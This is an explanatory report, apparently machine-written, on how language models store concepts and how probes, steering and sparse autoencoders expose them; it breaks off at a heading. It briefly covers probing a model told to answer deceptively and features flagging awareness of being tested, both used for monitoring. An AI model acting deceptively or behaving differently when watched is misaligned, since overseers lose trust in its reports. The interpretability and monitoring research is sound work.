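# Making the Learned Concepts of AI Systems Explicit, Monitorable and Editable

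## How neural networks store concepts, and three tests of access to them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes concepts such as "city" or "lie" into the weights, but large language models learn to handle both, and interpretability researchers study the internal patterns that make this possible. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. Closing the gap for a single concept could mean naming its pattern, monitoring the pattern while the model runs, or changing it. How hard each of these is depends on how the network stores concepts.

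### From a sentence to activations

Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that predicts the next piece of a text. To continue the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", the model splits it into tokens, here roughly one per word, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table that is part of the weights. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a large Chinese model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers in each vector. The activations, which are the numbers the layers compute, differ from one sentence to the next, while the weights stay the same.

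A layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At "is", an attention head compares a vector computed from "is" with vectors computed from that word and each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and mixes information from those words using the weights. If "France" gets most of the weight, the vector at "is" now contains information about France. The MLP then works on each position separately. Each of its hidden units, or neurons, takes a weighted sum of the incoming vector and passes it through a simple non-linear function. The classic choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the MLP's output. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should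 score highest.

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds to it:

x_new = x_old + F(x_old)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is only the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

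There is no reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to stand for anything in particular, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. There is more reason to expect it of neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each one separately.

The stream also carries the results of far more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The ratio per layer is higher in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each layer has 385 small MLPs ("experts") of 2,304 hidden units, or about 887,000 units for a stream of 5,120 dimensions, although the model activates at most 16 billion of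 its 552 billion backbone parameters for any one token.

### Concepts as directions

If layers communicate by adding vectors, a natural way to store a concept is as a vector to add. The linear representation hypothesis makes this into a claim: a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the strength of the concept to the distance along it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activations for a text as

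h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m

where zᵢ is how strongly feature i is present in the text and aᵢ is the vector that represents it. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as if both differences were the same gender direction.

The evidence is strong in some places and patchy in others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. It also collects counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which holds that every feature is a direction. Some language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle and numbers in addition problems on a spiral. The weak form holds only that some features are directions. This is surely true but nearly impossible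 to refute, since anyone can say that a counterexample is not one of the features the claim covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim limited to one model, one place in that model, one feature and one dataset.

A small model trained on moves in the board game Othello illustrates why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers trained to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy reached 99% when the classifiers were instead trained to read whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The model already had a linear direction for this feature, but earlier classifiers had not tested for it.

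A concept's direction can also change with context. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) compare the direction from circle to square among red shapes with the same direction among blue ones. They measure the similarity of the two with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical. In an image network trained on pictures of simple objects, the score did not rise steadily during training and levelled off well below 1. They also show mathematically that the lower the score, the more errors a shape classifier fitted on red examples makes on blue ones.

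### Superposition

A stream of 5,120 dimensions can have only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks do this. The simplest interesting case is small enough to work out on paper.

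A network can store three features in two dimensions by giving them vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5. The network can read a feature by taking the dot product of that feature's vector with the stored vector, then applying ReLU.

| Features active (strength 1) | Stored vector | Raw readings of 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
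|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two get false readings of −0.5, called interference. The interference is harmless here because ReLU sets negative values to zero. When two features are active, each reads at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and the information is lost.

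How well the arrangement works therefore depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three features is independently active in half of all inputs, two or more are active together half the time, and the scheme is useless. If each is active in one input in a hundred, two or more are active together in about 3 inputs in 10,000, which is roughly 1% of the inputs where any feature is active. When features are this sparse, the network can represent the third one with very little error from interference.

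Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress synthetic features into fewer dimensions than there were features, then reconstruct them. When the features were often active, the networks kept the most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the networks learned to store extra ones as opposed pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. Networks without the ReLU never did so. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real models, and researchers still dispute whether superposition explains what they see in the neurons of language models.

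It is mathematically possible for the stream to store far more features than it has dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each with a single dot product, and that the number needed is not much smaller. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width of the stream, as long as only a few are active at once.

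### Explicit, monitorable, editable

A concept is *explicit* if a person can name it and the name predicts when it is active on new inputs. The second condition is harder to meet. If a direction responds to "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille", a person might label it "French cities", but that label is wrong if the direction responds just as strongly to "Rome". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists several interpretations that convinced people and later turned out to be false. The paper treats any such label as a hypothesis to be tested by using it to predict activations.

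A concept is *monitorable* if someone can measure it reliably on new inputs and across versions of the model. This is usually done with a probe, a small classifier fitted to activations from labelled examples. Because activations have thousands of dimensions, a probe can easily rely on a coincidental pattern in the examples, so Sharkey and colleagues ask for tests on data that differ from the training set in relevant ways. Training a new version of the model also changes the directions that represent concepts, so an old probe may no longer fit. Probes may still be transferable, even between unrelated models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that probes translated from one language model to another, using a linear map fitted on neutral text, kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance available in the second model.

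A concept is *editable* if changing it produces the intended effect and leaves everything else unchanged. The triangle shows why the second condition is hard to meet. If feature 2 is active at strength 1, adding feature 1's vector lowers the reading of feature 2 to 0.5. Directions at right angles would prevent this, but according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), directions are rarely exactly perpendicular in practice and can drift between layers and languages. Other factors that happen to accompany a concept in the example texts can also contaminate the measured direction, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).

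Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. Garg and colleagues point out a geometric reason why this is true of monitoring and editing, which is that the vector used to read a feature need not be the vector used to write it. For example, a network might write "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). Although these vectors overlap, the vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with "cat" and 0 with "happy". The vector (0, 1.25) does the same for "happy". If an engineer strengthens "cat" by adding its reading vector, the reading of "cat" rises, but the reading of "happy" falls by 0.94. Adding the writing vector (1, 0) instead would leave the reading of "happy" unchanged.

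*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found a similar split in real models. Across three language models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The better steering directions were closer to the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Steering the models toward "unknown" on factual questions made them decline to answer more often, by 18–44 percentage points where they were wrong and uncertain but only 2–5 points where they were wrong and confident. It seldom turned a wrong answer into a right one.

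### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues call the first the formation of a representation and the second its use, and they criticize the literature for conflating the two.

Two models could compute identical activations up to layer 20, after which one uses the direction that marks a statement as false and the other has zeros for every weight that could read it. A probe at layer 20 scores the same on both, and more labelled data will not help, because the models differ only in later layers. An intervention can distinguish them by changing the activation along that direction, letting the run continue, and checking whether the output changes. The weights contain the answer in principle, but there are billions of them and a non-linear step in every layer, so in practice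 finding out requires running the altered computation.

In patching, a standard intervention, researchers save an activation from a run on "The capital of Italy is" and insert it at the same place in a run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried information about the country. Sharkey and colleagues note that the swap gives no information about what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

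Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between information being present in a model and the model using it. They studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary) to split the activations at layer 20 into features. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting these shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features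 flipped 1%.

An intervention that merely breaks a model will also change its answers, so the team checked that every output was still a valid "True" or "False", and all were. The gap was smaller in their held-out test, at 12% against 8.5%, and the experiment covers one probe in one model, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. The direction of the changes is more informative. The model used these features, but removing them did not make it honest: in a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, with no gain in accuracy.

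### What counts as "without retraining"

Retraining means training the model again on a broad body of data, which is slow and expensive and can alter anything in the model. The least invasive alternative leaves the weights untouched and changes activations during a run, for instance by adding a multiple of a concept's direction to the residual stream at one layer. The effect ends when the engineer stops making the change. A calculated change to the weights lasts longer. An engineer uses a formula and some measured activations to calculate how to alter one or a few weight matrices so that a particular input produces a different result, and everyone who runs the altered model gets that result. Brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples is a borderline case. It is targeted and takes little compute, but it is still training, and the training procedure determines which weights change.

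Every layer of a standard transformer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a person can do the same at any depth. But the stream's thousands of numbers aren't labelled the way a database labels a column "country", so somebody has to find the directions that represent concepts, again for each model and often for each layer. Newer designs keep this additive scheme but make it more complicated. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a residual stream widened into several parallel ones, four in V4.1-Flash, which each layer blends into a single input using proportions that depend on the text. Anyone placing a probe there has to decide whether to read the separate streams or the blend.

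All of these methods require access to the model's internals. Someone who uses a model through a chat window or an ordinary programming interface receives text and cannot record or change the model's activations. Anyone with enough hardware can try these methods on a model with published weights, but for other models, only the developer and those it gives access can do so.

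## Extracting concepts with sparse autoencoders

Fitting a probe requires labelled examples, so a probe can only find a concept that someone already had in mind. Researchers can instead train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. They then work out what each feature responds to. If the superposition hypothesis is right, these may be the features the model itself uses.

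### Rebuilding an activation from a few features

Researchers first run the language model over a large body of text, usually hundreds of millions of tokens or more, and save the activation h at one layer for every token. The SAE then encodes and decodes each activation:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Encoding gives z, a list with one strength per feature, most of them zero. Decoding multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec with length 1, and adds up the results and a constant vector to get ĥ, the rebuilt activation. There are usually many times more features than dimensions. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce

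L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared error is small when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The L1 term, ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets its weight. Without a limit like this, the SAE could rebuild activations well by using thousands of features at once, without any of them having to be meaningful.

In a small example, the activation is three numbers, h = (2, 1, 1), and the SAE has four features. For simplicity, the constants are zero and the encoder computes each feature's strength with a dot product. The SAE keeps the two strongest features.

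| Feature | Direction | Reading | Strength kept | Contribution to ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 | (0, 0.84, 1.12) |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0 | none |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 | none |

The rebuilt activation is (2, 0.84, 1.12), and the squared error is 0.04.

TopK sparsity keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and needs no L1 term. With an L1 term and λ = 0.4, the strengths that minimise the loss would be 1.8, 1.2, 0 and 0. The penalty removes the weak third feature, but it also reduces each strong one by 0.2. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this shrinkage as a systematic bias of L1 training. Two other variants avoid it. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features across a batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more than others. JumpReLU gives each feature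 its own threshold, passes anything above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength.

The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over tokens. An SAE that always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations in the example lay at an average squared distance of 4 from their mean, an error of 0.04 would leave 1% of the variance unexplained. Real SAEs do worse, typically explaining about 80% of the variance, according to agarriga's *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. Because a small error can still matter to later layers, researchers also replace h with ĥ in the model and measure how much its next-token predictions worsen.

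### How a feature gets its name

Training gives a feature a direction but no name. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical naming procedure. They collected up to 15 of the passages that activated a feature most strongly and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". They then gave the description to a separate instance of GPT-4o-mini, along with 50 passages that activated the feature at various strengths and 50 random passages that did not, and asked it which ones activated the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing scores about 0.5.

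Scores vary a lot. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a similar test on SAEs with about 32,000 features and got an average score of 0.72, with only a quarter of the descriptions above 0.8. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, warn that model-written descriptions are often too broad and change with the prompt and the model that writes them. A good score may also be due to the judging model's skill at guessing patterns. The test covers only the text that activates the feature, so finding out what the feature does to the model's output requires an intervention.

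### From small models to public releases

Two teams, one of them at Anthropic, applied SAEs to small language models in 2023. A single neuron in these models could respond to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, while separate SAE features responded to more specific categories such as DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and found more abstract features, including one that Shu and colleagues list as "sycophantic praise". Anthropic also briefly released a version of Claude with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up, which made the model talk about the bridge constantly.

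The largest collections since then are public. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Building it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, and its networks have more than a trillion parameters in total. *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs at three places in every layer. Each SAE has roughly 16,000 to a million features, with a target of 10 to 150 active at a time. The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate what an MLP computes.

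Alibaba's Qwen team followed with *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which has 14 sets of SAEs for seven models. The SAEs cover every layer and have 32,000 to 128,000 features, with 50 or 100 active at a time. In one demonstration, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how strongly they activated on this response, identified feature 6159 as a Chinese-language feature, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. Outsiders can use both collections but cannot fully reproduce them because, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both companies trained on proprietary text.

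### Splitting and absorption

Researchers have to choose how many features an SAE learns because the method doesn't determine the right number, and their choice affects what the features represent. When they train a wider SAE on the same activations, a general feature from the narrower one often splits into several specific ones. For example, a feature for French cities might be replaced by separate features for Paris, Lyon and Marseille. This is called feature splitting, and it makes it hard to argue that either SAE has found the units the model uses.

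Absorption is worse for anyone who relies on labels. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one feature for "starts with the letter L" and another for the word "lion". Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the initial L and one for the animal, each at strength 1. An SAE with a feature for each direction must activate both, for a total strength of 2. If training tilts the "lion" feature's direction halfway towards the L direction, that feature can reconstruct the whole activation alone, at a strength of 1.41. This lowers the loss because the reconstruction is equally accurate and sparser, but the feature labelled "starts with L" no longer activates on "lion".

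*A is for Absorption* (2024) proves this for pairs of concepts where the specific one always implies the general one. In the family of SAEs it analyses, reconstruction stays perfect at any degree of absorption, and the sparsity loss falls as absorption increases, provided the specific concept sometimes occurs. The flaw is therefore in the objective, and better training won't remove it. The naming test is also unlikely to detect absorption. A passage about lions would have to be among the 50 random passages that don't activate the feature, and even then it would lower the score by only one answer in a hundred.

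More data doesn't reliably help either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than one trained on 500 million. A more direct remedy is Matryoshka training, which requires a small group of features to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that contains the first, and so on. This pushes the features in the smallest group to stay general. Google DeepMind credits it with fixing certain flaws in the first Gemma Scope, but McDougall and colleagues still list as an open problem whether it helps with splitting.

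### Different seeds, different features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a "seed". If SAEs recovered the model's own features, the seed should hardly matter. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. To compare two SAEs, they paired features one to one in the way that maximized the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for encoders and decoders, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

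The first two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Even when all nine Pythia SAEs were compared, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, although its partner in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who trains one SAE will therefore miss some concepts that training with another seed would have found.

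In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the best defence so far. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and used a looser matching rule that required only a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

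They propose that the unstable features lie in a region of activation space that every SAE finds but divides up differently, much as two people can draw axes at different angles on the same sheet of paper and locate every point with either pair. To test whether this could cause the instability, they made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also closely fit those of other runs.

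This is good evidence that unstable features are more than noise, but it is of limited use for naming concepts. The shared region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the stream's, compared with 80% for the stable features. Knowing that region doesn't determine which directions inside it deserve names. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

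The sparsity method also affects stability. Only 0.3% of features were unstable in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs with a similar number of active features. With more training, the unstable share in TopK SAEs fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error when evaluating an SAE.

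### Very large activations

Some of the trouble has a more specific cause. In many models a few numbers in the residual stream become enormous at a few tokens, often including the first. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that because of these values a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of all variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE can rebuild that direction almost exactly and get an excellent score while doing badly on everything else. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, then

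unexplained share of everything else ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w)

For example, if w = 0.99, an SAE that explains 99.8% of the total variance leaves 20% of the variance outside the fraction w unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside w unexplained.

The dominant direction also makes the features that look most important the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. This happens because nothing in a TopK SAE favors one way of building the dominant direction over another. An SAE can build (10, 0) from one feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 10, or from two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength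 6.25, whose second coordinates cancel. Deleting one of the pair leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75), which adds a second coordinate that the original activation didn't have. This worsens the model's predictions a lot, so the deleted feature looks important, but another seed will produce a different pair.

An L1 penalty discourages the pair, because its strengths add up to 12.5 instead of 10. Adding a small L1 term to TopK training on GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 features found in another run from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or accuracy. Delisle and Tan instead remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output, which raised the share to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. This fixes the ranking, but the dictionary as a whole still depends on the seed, since the share of all its features found in another run stayed between 44% and 68%.

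Builders of public SAEs already deal with part of the problem. *Qwen-Scope* filtered out extremely large activations, which came mostly from the first token of each text in two of the smaller models. Gemma Scope 2 rescales activations before training, but Delisle and Tan found that its unexplained share outside the dominant direction was still about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share.

### Random directions and unreliable benchmarks

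Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the true features. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. They built each activation, a vector of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions, and gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, and the other three types recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

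The team then trained restricted SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at their random starting values, and another did the same with the encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. These baselines scored close to normal SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 on the naming test, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting a concept from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a fact such as a city's country without changing other facts about the city.

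The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, because it depends mostly on the soft-frozen version. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly always close to right angles. Truly random directions did worse. With JumpReLU, they explained 58% of the variance, against 79% for the soft-frozen version and 85% for normal training. In the editing test with BatchTopK, they scored 0.57–0.62 against 0.72–0.74.

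The criticism holds fully only for the detection test. With the right sparsity setting, random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present the result as evidence against current tests, not against SAEs.

Other studies support their view of the tests. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had no learned concepts to find. The features could still get high naming scores, but hardly any reappeared across seeds, which makes stability the more useful of the two checks. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on smaller amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. Increasing the training data from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised the share of strictly matched features from 2% to 29% in one model. Yet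 several scores on SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, barely changed, and others varied with no clear trend.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines how much SAEBench scores vary when researchers repeat a test with a new seed, whether they track the recovery of known features, and whether they distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. McDougall and colleagues, discussing Gemma Scope 2, write that the field has no consensus on a good measure of SAE quality.

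### Finding concepts nobody had listed

Most of these tests measure whether SAE features match concepts that people already know. An ordinary probe is usually better at detecting a concept when labelled examples are available, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted effort towards probes for a time. But people can't label examples of a concept they haven't thought of, so they can't train a probe to detect it.

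Anthropic uses SAEs in this way. Its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes researchers starting from a transcript in which a model behaved worryingly and looking at which features were active. Some of these features indicate general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being tested, and the team can then use them as probes on other transcripts. Many of the flaws above do less harm here, because an unstable or badly named feature wastes some of a researcher's time, whereas in an automatic monitor it would keep causing errors.

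A bigger obstacle is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic tried averaging activations over a whole turn of conversation and training an SAE on the averages. In one test, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less accurate for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% against 95% for the ordinary features. Anthropic describes these results as preliminary.

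Even for discovery, an SAE can show that a concept is present, but not that it is absent. It may miss a concept because of the random seed, because other features absorbed the concept, or because the concept was too rare. Training several SAEs with different seeds reduces the first risk. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from independent runs and built new SAEs from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAEs were nearly as accurate as usual and had far fewer unstable features.

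### What a label supports

If a feature has a well-tested label, it is reasonable to infer that the concept is probably present when the feature is active, but not that the concept is absent when the feature is silent. Suppose that a feature is active in 500 out of 100,000 passages, and that its description lets a judge correctly classify 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that do not. Its naming score is 0.90, as good as the average for normal SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' test. The judge would pick out 450 of the active passages and 9,950 inactive ones. Although 90% of the active passages fit the label, the feature is active in only about one in 23 of all the passages that fit it. Absorption makes it even less safe to infer from a silent feature that the concept is absent.

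The first inference also holds only for text like that in the test. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) changed the context, format or wording of 1,000 prompts while keeping the request the same. In all 27 SAEs, across eight language models, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper changed the active features more than small edits to words and punctuation did. An engineer using a label from web text in a chat product should therefore score it again on chats, including chats that contain the concept, where the feature might fail to activate.

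## Reading concepts from individual neurons

Neurons are part of the model itself, so researchers studying the same model can use each other's tested neuron labels. The features of a sparse autoencoder, by contrast, depend partly on its random seed, size and sparsity method. Researchers started by trying to label neurons and largely gave up in 2023, but some returned to neurons in late 2026.

### Why researchers gave up

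In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2. A model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the neuron was scored on how well the predictions matched its real activations. OpenAI announced that the project covered all 307,200 neurons and acknowledged that GPT-4 explained them less well than people did. In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls that the project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

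Even the good explanations did badly under closer inspection. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested whether a neuron activated on all the text that fitted its explanation and on no other text, and whether intervening on the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. The explanations GPT-4 was most confident in still had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons they described had little or no effect. In the same year, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Superposition seemed to explain these failures, and SAEs seemed to offer a way around them.

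### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most current language models use gated neurons, which are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neuron described earlier. A gated neuron takes two weighted sums of the incoming vector x, called the gate and the up value, and combines them into one activation:

g = w_gate · x,  u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then adds a × w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is a vector that stays fixed after training. The text affects how much of w_out the neuron adds, and with which sign, but doesn't change the direction of w_out.

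| Gate g | Up value u | Activation a | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7 w_out |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7 w_out |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.3 w_out |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.3 w_out |

The neuron does almost nothing when its gate is strongly negative. When the gate is open, it can push the stream in either of two opposite directions, called "neuron poles". *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strong positive activation, at one pole, requires an input close to the sum of the gate and up vectors, while a strong negative activation, at the other, requires an input close to their difference. These two input directions are roughly at right angles, so anyone who looks at a neuron's strongest activations without separating them by sign may see two unrelated functions in a neuron that has one function per pole.

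### Cammarata's argument

Cammarata, now at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped build the case against interpreting individual neurons. Early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, but 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A single neuron responded to many kinds of car in the smaller versions, while separate neurons responded to specific cars in the larger ones.

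This is strong evidence that the mess in InceptionV1's last layer was avoidable, but weaker evidence about its cause, because the improved network is a different network. To investigate the cause, Cammarata went back to the old examples. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing "car" where later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, he also thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share.

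The essay calls such cases recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to related ones as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find the pairing of "iy" and "do it yourself" arbitrary, but the training history shows how they are connected. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original form and followed the least legible neurons he could find, they had developed in the same way.

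The essay's main evidence from language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. A neuron for the *Titanic* also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Cammarata says that whether this is one job or three is a matter of definition, and he advises against treating the percentages as precise. The 1.7% and 90% figures come from two projects that studied different models, with different tools and different standards for what counts as interpretable, so the increase does not measure how much cleaner networks have become.

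### Testing the descriptions

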